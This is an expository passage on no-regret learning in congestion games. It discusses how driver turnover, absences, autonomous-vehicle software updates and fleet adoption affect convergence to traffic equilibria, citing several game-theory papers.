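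Crippa and colleagues prove that if the game never changes, the stricter benchmark allows essentially the same long-run patterns as ordinary no-regret learning. Wasteful patterns such as the lottery over even and odd roads can therefore still occur.

*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proposes a smoother measure of regret, in which the weight of past results declines exponentially. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a result from ten days ago counts 35 percent as much as today's. The paper gives conditions under which this regret falls to zero and the players track a moving equilibrium. However, it covers only two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, while congestion can make all drivers worse off.

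Temporary absences are easier to deal with than permanent departures. *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations* (Al Taha, Rokade and Parise, 2024) studies a fixed pool of players, each of whom takes part in a round with a certain probability. Absent players keep their strategies until they return. If players adjust in steps that shrink at a suitable rate, they converge to an equilibrium of the average game, which is close to an equilibrium on most days.

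If 10,000 commuters each worked from home one day in five, about 2,000 would be absent each day, 20 times the number who leave under 1 percent turnover. The commuters could still learn to share the roads, because the same people would return with their experience. However, the theorem does not directly apply to route choice, because it requires strong monotonicity, a condition that implies a single equilibrium. Two identical roads have many equilibria, since any half of the drivers can take either road.

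Permanent turnover could also undo Hu and colleagues' result that differences between learners fade as experience accumulates. They leave changing opponents to future work, but their averaging rule implies that a steady supply of newcomers would probably keep the population mixed. Under that rule, a driver on day 1,000 barely reacts to one more trip, while a driver on their second day gives it half the weight in their average.

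### Many changes on the same day

If each of 10,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of being replaced each day, about 100 are replaced daily, with a standard deviation of about 10. A software update could alter 2,000 AVs overnight, as many as ordinary turnover replaces in 20 days. Lykouris and colleagues state that most of their results also hold if an adversary chooses who leaves, subject to a limit on replacements per round. A large update could exceed this limit.

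They do not discuss software updates, but their proof suggests that rare updates need not ruin the long-run average. The result depends on how many changes each driver experiences over the whole period, not on whether different drivers' changes coincide. An updated AV still has the same trip to make, so its planned route can stay the same. The update matters if it erases what the car has learned or changes how it learns.

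A yearly update that erased the cars' memories would add only one new stretch per car per year. Monthly updates, combined with 1 percent turnover, would raise the cars' average regret from 0.10 to about 0.24 on the table's rough scale. If an update installed an algorithm that reacted too strongly, 2,000 vehicles would stop being adaptive learners on the same day, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

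The long-run average travel time can also stay good despite a very bad week. If trips took twice as long for five working days after a yearly update, the annual average would rise by only 2 percent, but commuters and emergency services would notice the delays. A city would therefore need to test large updates or introduce them gradually, whatever the theorem implies about averages.

The adoption of AVs is a slower change. If 4,000 of the 10,000 drivers switched to AVs over ten years of 250 working days, an average of 1.6 would switch each day. The model can treat each switch as an ordinary replacement, but unlike random turnover, these changes accumulate in one direction, and human drivers would have to keep adjusting for a decade. The model keeps the number of vehicles and the travel-time formulas fixed, although AVs could make additional empty trips or change road capacity.

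The Kraków simulations represent adoption very differently, because all the AVs arrive on a single day and nobody joins or leaves afterwards.

Fleets also raise the question of what happens to a vehicle's knowledge when it leaves. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Open Multi-Coalition Games* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coalitions whose members cooperate with one another and compete with other coalitions. Both individual members and whole coalitions can join or leave. Each member holds part of the information its coalition needs to improve its decisions, and passes it to its remaining neighbours in the communication network when it leaves. If the step sizes shrink suitably, the players converge to an equilibrium. The simulation is not about traffic, but an AV fleet without a central computer could use a similar method.

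Members may join at any time, but no member may leave at the same time as all its neighbours, because no one would be left to receive the information. Lei and colleagues compare this to a company that keeps some experienced employees in every department. An outage that disconnected most of a fleet's cars at once would probably violate the condition.
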